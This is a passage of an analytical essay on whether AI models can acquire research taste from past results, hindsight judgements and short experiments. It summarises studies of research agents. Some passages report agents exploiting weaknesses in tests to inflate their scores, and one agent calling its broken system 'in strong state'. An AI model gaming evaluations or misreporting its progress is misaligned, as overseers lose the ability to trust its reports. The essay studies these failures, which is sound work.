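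A defender of the strong claim could reply that citations aren't really the outcomes of those projects, because a citation count measures how people received a finished paper, not whether the project achieved what its authors hoped. If the compression researcher had published the promising first trial straight away, the paper might have attracted many citations before anyone discovered that the savings disappear on larger models. A learner would then have judged the project a good choice.

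This is a strong objection to treating citation records as a full substitute for experience. The records also leave out most abandoned projects. Each training pair provides at most one bit of information, much less than the researcher would learn from four months on the compression project.

A learner could also find out about failures and their causes from other people's records, if researchers kept and shared them, so these gaps do not support the strong claim. To learn whether savings on a small model usually carry over to a large one, it would need the results of past experiments, including the disappointing ones.

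## Learning from past experimental results

Machine-learning papers usually include tables comparing several methods on the same benchmarks (standard tests). A learner could study thousands of these comparisons without running any experiments. Unlike citation counts, the comparisons show whether an idea worked.

### Predicting which idea works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on such comparisons. The model takes a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and predicts which idea performed better.

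To build the examples, Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract ideas and results from papers at leading AI conferences. They paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both, because results from different papers may differ for unrelated reasons, such as how each team prepared the data. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so they took each rival's description from the paper that introduced it. All descriptions left out the results. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one, and dropped pairs that tied or had fewer than three benchmarks. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and over four rounds of rechecking the error rate fell from 11% to 2.5%.

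Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, meaning they trained it further on the training pairs with the correct answers. They also gave it a search system that finds and summarises relevant earlier papers. On a sample of 600 pairs, summaries of whole papers raised the score of GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning from 42% to 53%, while abstracts alone lowered it to 39%.

If the model's training data had included the results, the test would measure memory. Every test pair therefore included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off, and the search system returned only papers from before that date.

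The fine-tuned system was right on 77% of the test pairs, where a pair counted only if the system gave the right answer with the ideas in both orders. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule, so these models may have had some ability, although Wen and colleagues call their results no better than guessing. Fine-tuning taught the model more than consistency, because a model that scores 52% under this rule can get at most 76% of its individual answers right, and the fine-tuned system got 77% of pairs right in both orders.

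It is harder to say what the system learned, because it gives answers without reasons. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own explanations left its score at 48%. New methods usually win in the papers that introduce them, so a model could score well by picking the newer idea. But Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as favouring more specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one. The system therefore seems to use some of these shortcuts without depending on them.

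### Comparison with experts

For a harder set of 45 pairs on language processing, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, who had written 19 papers each on average. Five researchers with a background in the topic voted on each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher for each topic gives 60%, but that overstates human accuracy because the best researchers were chosen by their results on the same pairs.

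A difference of seven pairs could be partly luck, and nine minutes is much less time than anyone would spend choosing a project. Even so, the result is some evidence against the strong claim. These researchers had years of feedback from their own projects, yet as a group they did no better than chance at predicting results in their own field. This is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition where feedback is slow and ambiguous. The model did at least as well after learning only from other people's projects.

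The strictest check on leakage used ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers in an earlier study had carried out 35 new ideas for prompting language models, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline (the existing method it was meant to beat). Excluding ties, the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. A system that always favoured the baseline could also score well if most of the new ideas failed. The evidence on unpublished ideas is therefore encouraging but much weaker than the evidence on published ones, where the system scored 77%.

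The earlier *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that models were better than experts on BrainBench, a test of telling real neuroscience abstracts from copies with altered results. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later combined the judgements of models and experts on the same kind of test. Predicting a result is harder without a finished abstract to recognise. On *SciPredict*, a set of 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry, models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%.

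### Newer models and smaller ones

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a small model can learn the same skill. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and used most of them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. With each test pair presented in both orders, it scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model was not predicting later research. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best version of the trained model scored 67.5%. On leaderboard results from 2024 onwards in other areas, such as speech synthesis, the best version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%.

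Mule and colleagues also had some versions of the model write out their reasoning before making a prediction, and rewarded them for correct predictions. One of these versions often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. A researcher who learned from the model's explanations could pick up bad habits even when its predictions were correct.

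Models without special training have also become useful predictors, at least for small experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to working programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score, and half were meant to worsen it while seeming reasonable. Five models, including the three that had proposed the changes, then read the code and predicted the new score. Across 269 changes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction 82% of the time and Kimi K3 69%. Opus 5.5 was less accurate about the size of the change. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half their variation with the actual results, and it underestimated large changes in score.

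Some mistakes were large. When asked to make a dog-breed classifier worse, GPT-6 Astra proposed multiplying by ten a penalty that keeps the classifier simple. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop a lot, but it rose substantially. Each run lasted at most 15 minutes, so these results concern tactical taste.

### Finding the best of eight ideas

Even modest accuracy helps when ideas are cheap and experiments are expensive. Suppose a laboratory has eight ideas for compressing models and can afford to test one. A judge with a pairwise accuracy of 0.75 compares them in a knockout, which takes three rounds. The best idea must win every round, so the judge finds it with probability

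0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

or 42%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The worst idea would have to win three comparisons it ought to lose, which happens only 1.6% of the time.

This assumes that the judge is equally accurate in each round and that its errors are independent. Later rounds are usually harder because most weak ideas are gone. Mule and colleagues' model, for example, was right on 86% of pairs about two standard deviations apart but only 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart. If the judge's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.70 and then 0.60, it would find the best idea about 32% of the time. A judge biased against the best idea, perhaps because that idea looks too simple, would do even worse.

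Failing to pick the best idea matters less if the chosen idea is nearly as good. Bansal and colleagues estimate that, if predictions and results follow bell curves, the gain over an average idea from a model's top-ranked idea is, on average, √R² times the gain from the best idea. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%.

In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a research agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout, and the agent ran only the winner. On 20 machine-learning tasks, this raised the average score after 24 hours from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 means matching the best published result. Running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the language model's choices gave about two-fifths of that improvement without the extra runs.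 In a separate test, leading models without special training picked the better of two programs 65% to 67% of the time.

### What a benchmark win leaves out

A laboratory can use a judge of this kind to find out which of two compression methods is likely to score higher, but not whether compression is worth working on. The judge can only compare ideas that have the same goal, and no benchmark measures both a compression project and a forecasting project. Choosing between such projects is a central part of strategic taste.

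Benchmarks can be a poor guide to which idea is better, even when the goal is fixed. Wen and colleagues label the idea that wins on more benchmarks as better, regardless of the margins, so an idea that wins narrowly on three and loses badly on two is labelled better. A method that adds a little accuracy at ten times the cost could also win, though few people would use it.

Testing the idea most likely to score well may not be the most informative experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment and can save the computing time for uncertain ones. In the compression project, choosing by predicted score would favour refining the method over the more informative test on a medium-sized model. A predictor helps researchers choose informative experiments only if it also indicates how uncertain each result is.

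### Anticipating the next paper

Someone also has to think of the ideas before a judge can compare them. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do this by having it read summaries of two earlier papers and predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. If the later paper were AlphaGo's, one earlier paper might show that neural networks can choose promising actions, and the other that a program can improve by playing against itself. The target would be the idea of combining the two to play Go.

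He-Yueya and colleagues used a language model to read each later paper, identify two papers whose ideas it combined, and state the resulting insight. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model on 10,335 examples from language processing papers published before July 2023. For each example, the small model wrote eight proposals, and another model rewarded each with a score from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real insight. The reward therefore reflected which idea other researchers had pursued and published, and did not directly measure how well that idea worked.

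On later papers from eight fields, the original model averaged 4.75; its proposals were often on the right topic but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. The trained model scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro even when neither earlier paper had appeared in its training examples, and it also improved in fields outside language processing. Training the same small model to imitate the real insights helped only slightly. A different model scored the test, so the gain is less likely to have come from exploiting one judge's weaknesses. Two PhD students also found the trained model's proposals closer to the real insight than the original model's in about 90% of a small set of comparisons.

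The model's task was much easier than a researcher's, because whatever chose the two earlier papers had already processed the later one. A field with 10,000 papers has about 50 million possible pairs, and knowing which pair to combine may be most of the discovery. The small model dates from 2025, so its earlier training data may also have included some of the test papers, although that can't explain why it improved so much after this training.

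The reward also penalises a good idea if researchers published a different one. Scientific Judge, the model trained on citations, rated the trained model's proposals above the original model's 68% of the time, but nobody carried out either set. *GIANTS* is good evidence that a model can learn how researchers typically build on earlier work, but much weaker evidence that it can learn which ideas are worth pursuing.

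### Missing failures

Published papers leave out most failures, so a model that learns from them may get a distorted picture of what works. Wen and colleagues' pairs do contain losing ideas, but many of these are established methods that had done well in earlier papers.

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, gathers evidence on the size of this publication bias. In one comparison of psychology papers, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, but only 44% did so when the journal had promised to publish whatever the authors found. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the distortion as

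gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan's rough estimate is 92% − 36%, or 56 percentage points.

Suppose 20 groups test a compression method that makes no real difference, and two of them get a good result by chance. If only those two publish, a learner will see two successes and no failures.

Published comparisons can also be unfair. Lee describes a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak versions of the standard methods. If researchers tune their own method much more than its rival, a pair drawn from their paper may have the wrong label. Checking the label against the paper, as Wen and colleagues' students did, would not reveal the mistake.

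It is less clear how much this bias affects models' predictions. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge the soundness of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and found the models were generally too optimistic. However, Bansal and colleagues' models predicted almost no change on average for ideas that made no difference. These models could read the code, which may lead to less optimism than reading a well-written proposal.

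Adding failures to the record should help. Lee cites a study in which a language model predicted chemical reactions better after training on failed reactions as well as successful ones. Lee also proposes testing whether records of failed clinical trials improve predictions about other trials, but has not run the experiment.

### When methods change

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made their own record of 2,653 experiments, including ones that brought no improvement. The experiments covered nine settings for training or running AI models and took about 172,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. The researchers put records of past experiments in a language model's prompt and asked it to predict the effects of new changes. In five settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predictions and results from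 0.51 to 0.77. In one of these settings, they compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62).

Records from other settings also raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five settings that had no records of their own. Wang and colleagues then simulated a research project with a budget of 24 experiments. Starting with records from other settings increased the best improvement found by 11.6%, compared with 15.8% for records from the same setting. Baig and colleagues found no such consistent benefit when they put experts' preferences in prompts, although predicting someone's opinion is a different task from predicting a measured result.

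Past results can mislead when a new experiment starts from a different baseline. In several settings, switching to variants of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, had usually improved results. A simple statistical method based on the most similar past experiments therefore predicted that one such variant would improve the result by 0.018 in the Nanochat setting. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, given a description of Nanochat but no past records, predicted that the change would worsen the result by 0.035.

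A learner therefore has to know why an old result came out as it did. Two hundred old papers might show that savings from compression usually carry over to larger models, but newer models might use more of their capacity and so leave less to compress. The learner could find this out from someone else's recent experiments, but not from the old papers.

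## Learning when to abandon a direction

Past results can help a researcher choose between ideas before starting work. Once a project is under way, it produces its own results, and the researcher has to decide whether they are bad enough to justify abandoning it. These results may arrive within days, but the researcher may never find out whether abandoning the project was right.

### When to stop

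In simplified form, continuing is worthwhile only if

p × V − C > A

where p is the probability that the project will succeed, V is the value of success, C is the cost of the remaining work apart from the researcher's time, and A is what the researcher could expect to gain by spending that time on the best alternative. The work already done doesn't count, because stopping can't recover it.

Suppose that in the second week the compression researcher gives the project a 50% chance of success. Success would be worth 100 points, and the remaining computing would cost 10. The forecasting project would bring an expected 20 points in the same time. Continuing is then worth

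0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

so the researcher carries on. They then spend a day testing a medium-sized model, and most of the savings disappear. Suppose this happens with 80% of the methods that go on to fail and 20% of those that go on to succeed. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

and continuing is worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points. The researcher should switch to forecasting. Compression still has a positive expected value, so a researcher with no better idea should carry on with it.

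A less informative test might not justify switching. If 60% of failing methods and 40% of successful ones produced the same bad result, the chance of success would fall only to 40%, and continuing would still be worth 30 points, more than the alternative. The researcher therefore has to know how much a bad result lowers the chance of success. The test takes a day, but estimating the percentages requires knowing how similar projects ended.

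Knowing when to abandon a direction may be partly a habit of reasoning. *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Innovation* (Novelli, Coali and Gambardella, 2022) models how entrepreneurs revise their estimates of what a business is worth. The model suggests that entrepreneurs who take a scientific approach lower their estimates sooner and faster, and end more projects. If the approach itself causes the difference, people could learn to stop sooner without first seeing many long projects through.

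### Agents that persist too long or give up too soon

AI agents often carry on with ideas that aren't working. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents five problems from prominent machine-learning papers of 2025, with code for existing methods but not for the method each paper proposed. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 worth of model use for each attempt. It beat the best existing method in one of 15 attempts, where it also beat the paper's own method.

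Agents often committed to an idea without basic checks, such as reproducing the score of an existing method. When results were poor, they blamed the settings or training time and kept tuning. In one run, the agent described its system as "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method.

That agent was overconfident, but its idea was not weak. Garikaparthi and colleagues had given it a description of the paper's successful method as a hint. The part of its program that should have generated extra training data never produced any. The agent needed to repair the program rather than drop the idea.

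Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt at each problem another 12 hours and $10, but this did not help. The agents mostly used the extra time and money for retries. On one problem, more than 20 attempts all followed the same basic method. Agents could also give up too soon. One cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because it took their empty logs as a sign of failure.

Newer models have made both mistakes in a single project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' submissions and rejected both. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from what a model expects.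 It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after small tests on mostly artificial data, and then decided to write a paper arguing that no such method could work. It kept to that plan, although more than 100 hours remained and ten rounds of AI review all ended in rejection.

This agent treated weak evidence against its first ideas as decisive, then gave too little weight to repeated evidence against its paper. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and did not let the agent abandon the project. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them showed many of the same problems.

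Simple rules can help agents that give up on a direction too soon. In Du and Chung (2026), *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, six agents investigated questions from published papers without seeing the findings. Each agent had to commit to a direction for a fixed period, and a supervising agent allowed changes only in exceptional cases. The agents also had to pause regularly and consider whether their direction was important enough to pursue. On one question, about whether a game-playing AI makes plans, they rediscovered 75.8% of the original paper's findings, compared with 57.9% without the commitments and pauses.

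Agents benefited from this rule without having to learn from finished projects. But Du and Chung chose questions that had already led to successful papers, so a persistent agent always had something to find. The same rule would keep an agent working on the compression project after it should have stopped. Du and Chung also removed the commitments and the pauses together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

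### Judging wrong turns with hindsight

Someone who knows how a project ended can often identify the decision that went wrong. A learner could learn much more from hindsight labels on individual decisions than from a single result at the end, if the person or model assigning the labels is usually right.

Anthropic tested this on real work from January to March 2026, in which its researchers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to investigate open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered. Various Claude models then read only the part of the session before that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

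Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the proposal 51% of the time when it came from Claude Opus 4.5, 55% for Opus 4.6, 59% for Opus 4.7, and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, but the scores rise steadily across the four models, so the improvement is unlikely to be just luck.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of beating it. The scores therefore do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Even with this advantage, Opus 4.5 failed to improve on a known detour about half the time, perhaps because it often proposed the same detour, which would have looked reasonable before anyone knew where it led.

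To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The judge rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. So it did not simply favour AI proposals, although it might still have favoured a style of answer that newer Claude models share.

The two sets can be combined in a rough estimate. Suppose a share f of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong, and that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. The judge would then prefer the model's proposal on a share

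0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of decisions. If one decision in ten is a detour, that is about 24%. It exceeds half only if more than 68% of the researcher's decisions are detours. A model with these scores could be useful for a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

Even when a model is used only for second opinions, someone has to know when to ask for one. Anthropic stopped each session just before a mistake, but researchers at work get no warning that their next step will be a mistake. A model that proposes a good next step when asked might not interrupt a failing line of work on its own. Anthropic still lists recognising dead ends among the things people do better than models for now.

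The test does show that a judge with hindsight can label decisions within a working session. This is easiest when the rest of the session contains the answer. If a researcher later finds out why a training run was crashing, the judge can check whether the model's proposal would have uncovered that cause. The judge has much less evidence when a session ends without a solution, because it never sees what would have happened after the model's step.

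Hindsight can also make a good decision look bad. Before the test on the medium-sized model, the compression researcher was right to continue, because the project had an even chance of success and was worth twice the alternative. Half of such projects will still fail, and a judge who knows that a project failed may call the decision to continue a mistake. A learner that sees every case can still discover the even odds, but one trained only on the failures would conclude that it should always stop. The 129 detours alone would therefore make a poor training set, even with accurate labels. The learner would also need decisions that turned out well, in roughly the proportions found in real work.

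Anthropic did not train a model on these labels. The quantum-algorithms system described earlier learned from hindsight but improved only slightly. Anthropic doesn't say what training made Mythos Preview better than Opus 4.5 at this test. That training may have included long tasks with outcome rewards, so the improvement is not evidence that a model can acquire this judgement without them. The sessions also weren't months-long projects, in which a wrong turn may not become obvious until long after it happens.

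Newer models have kept improving at tactical decisions. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by human experts on TasteVal, which tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, but not how well it chooses problems.

### The results nobody sees

A researcher who considers five experiments and runs one gets a result only for that one, and a researcher who drops the compression project in the sixth week won't discover whether another month would have saved it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. The recorded outcomes are therefore not a random sample, because they depend on the decisions that someone wants to improve.

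Missing outcome data affects some conclusions more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted AI to help decide on small loans. Repayment records showed whether the AI was right when it would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but there were no repayments to check when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

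In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, researchers continued 60 and dropped 40. One AI adviser would have stopped 15 of the 60, and the records show how many of those 15 succeeded. Another would have continued 15 of the 40. Anywhere from none to all of those 15 might have succeeded, and the records alone can't narrow this range. So it is much easier to learn from records that researchers persist too long than that they give up too soon.

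The missing results can also distort how a learner interprets a bad test. In the compression example, 20% of successful methods did badly at first on a medium-sized model. If everyone drops a method after such a result, the records will contain no recoveries, and a learner studying them will conclude that these methods can't recover. It will then advise others to drop similar projects, so no one will discover the mistake.

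This problem does not support the strong claim, because long-horizon outcome feedback has the same gap. A researcher can spend twenty years on their own projects without finding out what would have become of the ones they dropped. But unlike a learner who has only old records, the researcher can continue a doubtful project to see what becomes of it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around the problem with a method they call contraction, which uses differences between judges. When courts assign similar cases to different judges, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. An algorithm can start with the defendants the lenient judge released and remove those it ranks as riskiest until its release rate matches the stricter judge's. The researchers can then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court with how many of those released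 by the stricter judge did.

A similar comparison could work for laboratories. Suppose a laboratory continues 90 of 100 projects after an early test, and 18 of them succeed. A stricter rule would have stopped the 30 of these with the weakest early results, avoiding 29 failures but losing one success. The comparison doesn't show whether the laboratory should have continued the ten projects it dropped. Laboratories also choose their own projects, so a rule that works for one may not suit another.

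Another remedy is to use experts' agreement where results are missing, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) does. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that if several decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the learner counts it as a failure. This may be reasonable when the experts have good grounds for agreeing, but the learner will treat any bias they share as if it were an experimental result.

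### Recording abandoned work

Research logs could give a learner some of the failed results that papers leave out. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from an investor, suggests recording the options a laboratory considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose one, all before the result arrives. The essay offers no evidence that such logs would teach taste, but recording the reasons beforehand makes sense because a researcher who writes the explanation afterwards may wrongly remember having doubted the compression project from the start.

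A useful log would also need to record why something failed. "Compression did not work" could mean that the idea was wrong, that the program had a bug, or that the test was too small to detect a benefit. The agent in *ResearchGym* whose program was broken would have left a misleading record if it had written only that the method scored badly.

Some research systems already keep records of this kind. The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which runs experiments on four-legged robots, stores failed explanations and unresolved hypotheses for use in later experiments. It chooses a direction using both these records and a separate model of one researcher's taste. The paper argues that a system can't use the score it is trying to improve to work out which directions to abandon.

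*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger record, with 4,465 histories of people's work on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The histories contain successive versions of each program, including approaches that the person later dropped. For seven competitions, Yan and colleagues compared people with two AI agents, Codex and MLEvolve, both using the same small OpenAI model. People made a major change of direction, such as replacing the type of model, in 25% of their revisions, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve. People's scores tended to improve over the three versions after such a change, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out.

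The best competitors also returned to approaches they had dropped, in 9% of the versions where this was possible. Of these returns, 78% led to a better score than the version they had gone back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. Dropping an approach by mistake does less harm if it can be picked up again. Returning also adds results the record would otherwise lack, though people probably return only to approaches they still think are promising.

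Yan and colleagues then wrote a short planning prompt based on the human histories. The prompt made the agent more like people in the habits it described and improved scores in some competitions, but the agent still divided its effort differently from people. So an agent can learn some of the habits of successful competitors from instructions alone. But research projects often have no measure of progress comparable to the frequent scores in competitions.

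Logs still don't contain the result of an experiment that nobody ran. To get it, a laboratory would sometimes have to run its second choice or continue a project it would normally drop. Suppose it randomly selects 20 projects it would have dropped and spends ten more weeks on each. If two succeed, its best estimate is that 10% of dropped projects would have worked, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. That is little information for 200 weeks of work. In the same time, the laboratory could run 1,000 one-day experiments and learn much more about the directions whose promise shows within a day.

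## Short experiments and replications in place of long projects

One-day experiments could reduce the need for long projects in two ways. The judgement a learner develops from them might also apply to longer work. Or the experiments might use so few resources that a laboratory can try many directions and needs less judgement about which to try.

Suppose that one direction in twenty works, but that three in ten work among those a researcher with good taste would pick. If each direction works with probability p, then trying n of them produces at least one success with probability

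1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A researcher without taste needs about 50 attempts for a 92% chance of success, while one with taste needs only seven. If each attempt takes four months, taste saves more than fourteen years. If each takes a day, it saves about six weeks. In a laboratory that can run all 50 at once, taste saves only computing time.

### Nine agents on one problem

At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a research problem on which results arrive within hours. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training examples. It stands in for a difficulty that people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

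gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy when the weak model is the only source of labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

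The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so they may have selected methods that happened to suit it. They sometimes raised their scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests instead of solving the problem. Still, the method behind the 97% also worked on separate sets of mathematics and programming problems.

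Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied another of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It improved the result by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular data and models. The compression project failed for a similar reason after a promising trial on a small model.

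People also made most of the strategic decisions. They chose the problem, the score, and models small enough to train in under two hours. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. This mattered a lot, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and recovered less of the gap.

Within those limits, judging ideas in advance did not help much. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas before any experiments, the agents did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. The agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers conclude that if only final results matter, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity.

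That conclusion is reasonable for this problem, where a wrong choice wastes a few hours. It would be less convincing if each of the nine directions took four months. The study also doesn't show that short experiments taught the agents strategic taste, because nobody trained Claude on the results. Whatever the agents learned stayed in their notes and code. They did show some tactical taste. When the researchers stopped prescribing a fixed workflow, the agents began to test doubtful assumptions with small experiments before starting a full training run.

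### Training a model on the results of its ideas

Short experiments can teach taste only if their results change which ideas the learner proposes next. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to make this happen. Its system takes an idea in ordinary language, has a language model write the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. The paper applies this system to improving a method for teaching mathematics to a small language model and to training another small model from scratch in less time.

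The first approach was evolutionary search. A model proposes 50 or 80 ideas, reads how they did, and proposes another batch. Some of the new ideas combine earlier ones that beat the starting method, and others deliberately try something different. The best results came within ten rounds:

| Problem | Starting method | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
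| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics is the best from a Stanford course that assigned students the same problem. The human training time comes from a public contest, and the search did not come close to it. The search did find better ideas than the same model found when it proposed as many ideas without seeing any results, so the feedback helped. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

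Search leaves the model unchanged, so the lessons from one problem don't carry over to the next. The second approach, reinforcement learning, could in principle make them permanent. Si and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model propose 128 or 256 ideas at a time and used each idea's score as its reward. Ideas that failed to run received zero. In mathematics, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

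Even the higher average may not mean better ideas. An idea that ran but changed nothing would score about 48%, like the starting method. If every idea that ran scored that, an average of 25.3% would mean that 53% of ideas ran, and 34.3% would mean that 71% did. The model could therefore have produced the whole gain by proposing changes that were easier to program. Si and colleagues found signs of this. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. On the training-time problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last.

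This kind of training rewards a high average score, but a researcher usually wants one excellent idea. Suppose a safe idea always scores 48%, and a bold one scores 65% one time in ten and otherwise fails to run, scoring zero. The bold idea averages 6.5%, so training discourages it, even though about 13 of 128 bold ideas would beat the safe one. Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear benefit.

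The model therefore learned to be cautious, which is close to the opposite of strategic taste. The short horizon probably did not cause this, because a laboratory that rewarded four-month projects by their average result would also teach its researchers to avoid bold ones. The experiment is evidence against rewarding average results, but it does not show whether another way of turning results into rewards would work better. Si and colleagues also did not test whether the winning ideas would help larger models.

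### Replicating a paper in an hour

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a different kind of short task. Their collection, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed, and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics chip to reproduce the finding.

Replication requires research decisions because papers leave out many details and most of the original experiments are far too large to repeat in an hour. The agent has to decide what it can shrink or omit while still testing the paper's claim. If the paper reported that a compression method saves memory on large models, the agent would need to find the smallest model on which that claim can be tested, which is nearly the same decision the compression researcher faces in the second week.

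An AI judge grades each attempt against a rubric written for that task. It checks whether the new figure matches the original, whether the experiment tests the claim, whether the agent used its time well, and whether it cheated. The reward thus depends partly on the result of someone else's finished project, the original figure, which the judge can see but the agent can't.

The judge also estimates how much each step contributed to the result, and training gives more weight to the steps that contributed more. This is one way to address the problem that a single score doesn't show which of many decisions was the mistake. When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, the agent's performance collapsed after about 50 more training steps.

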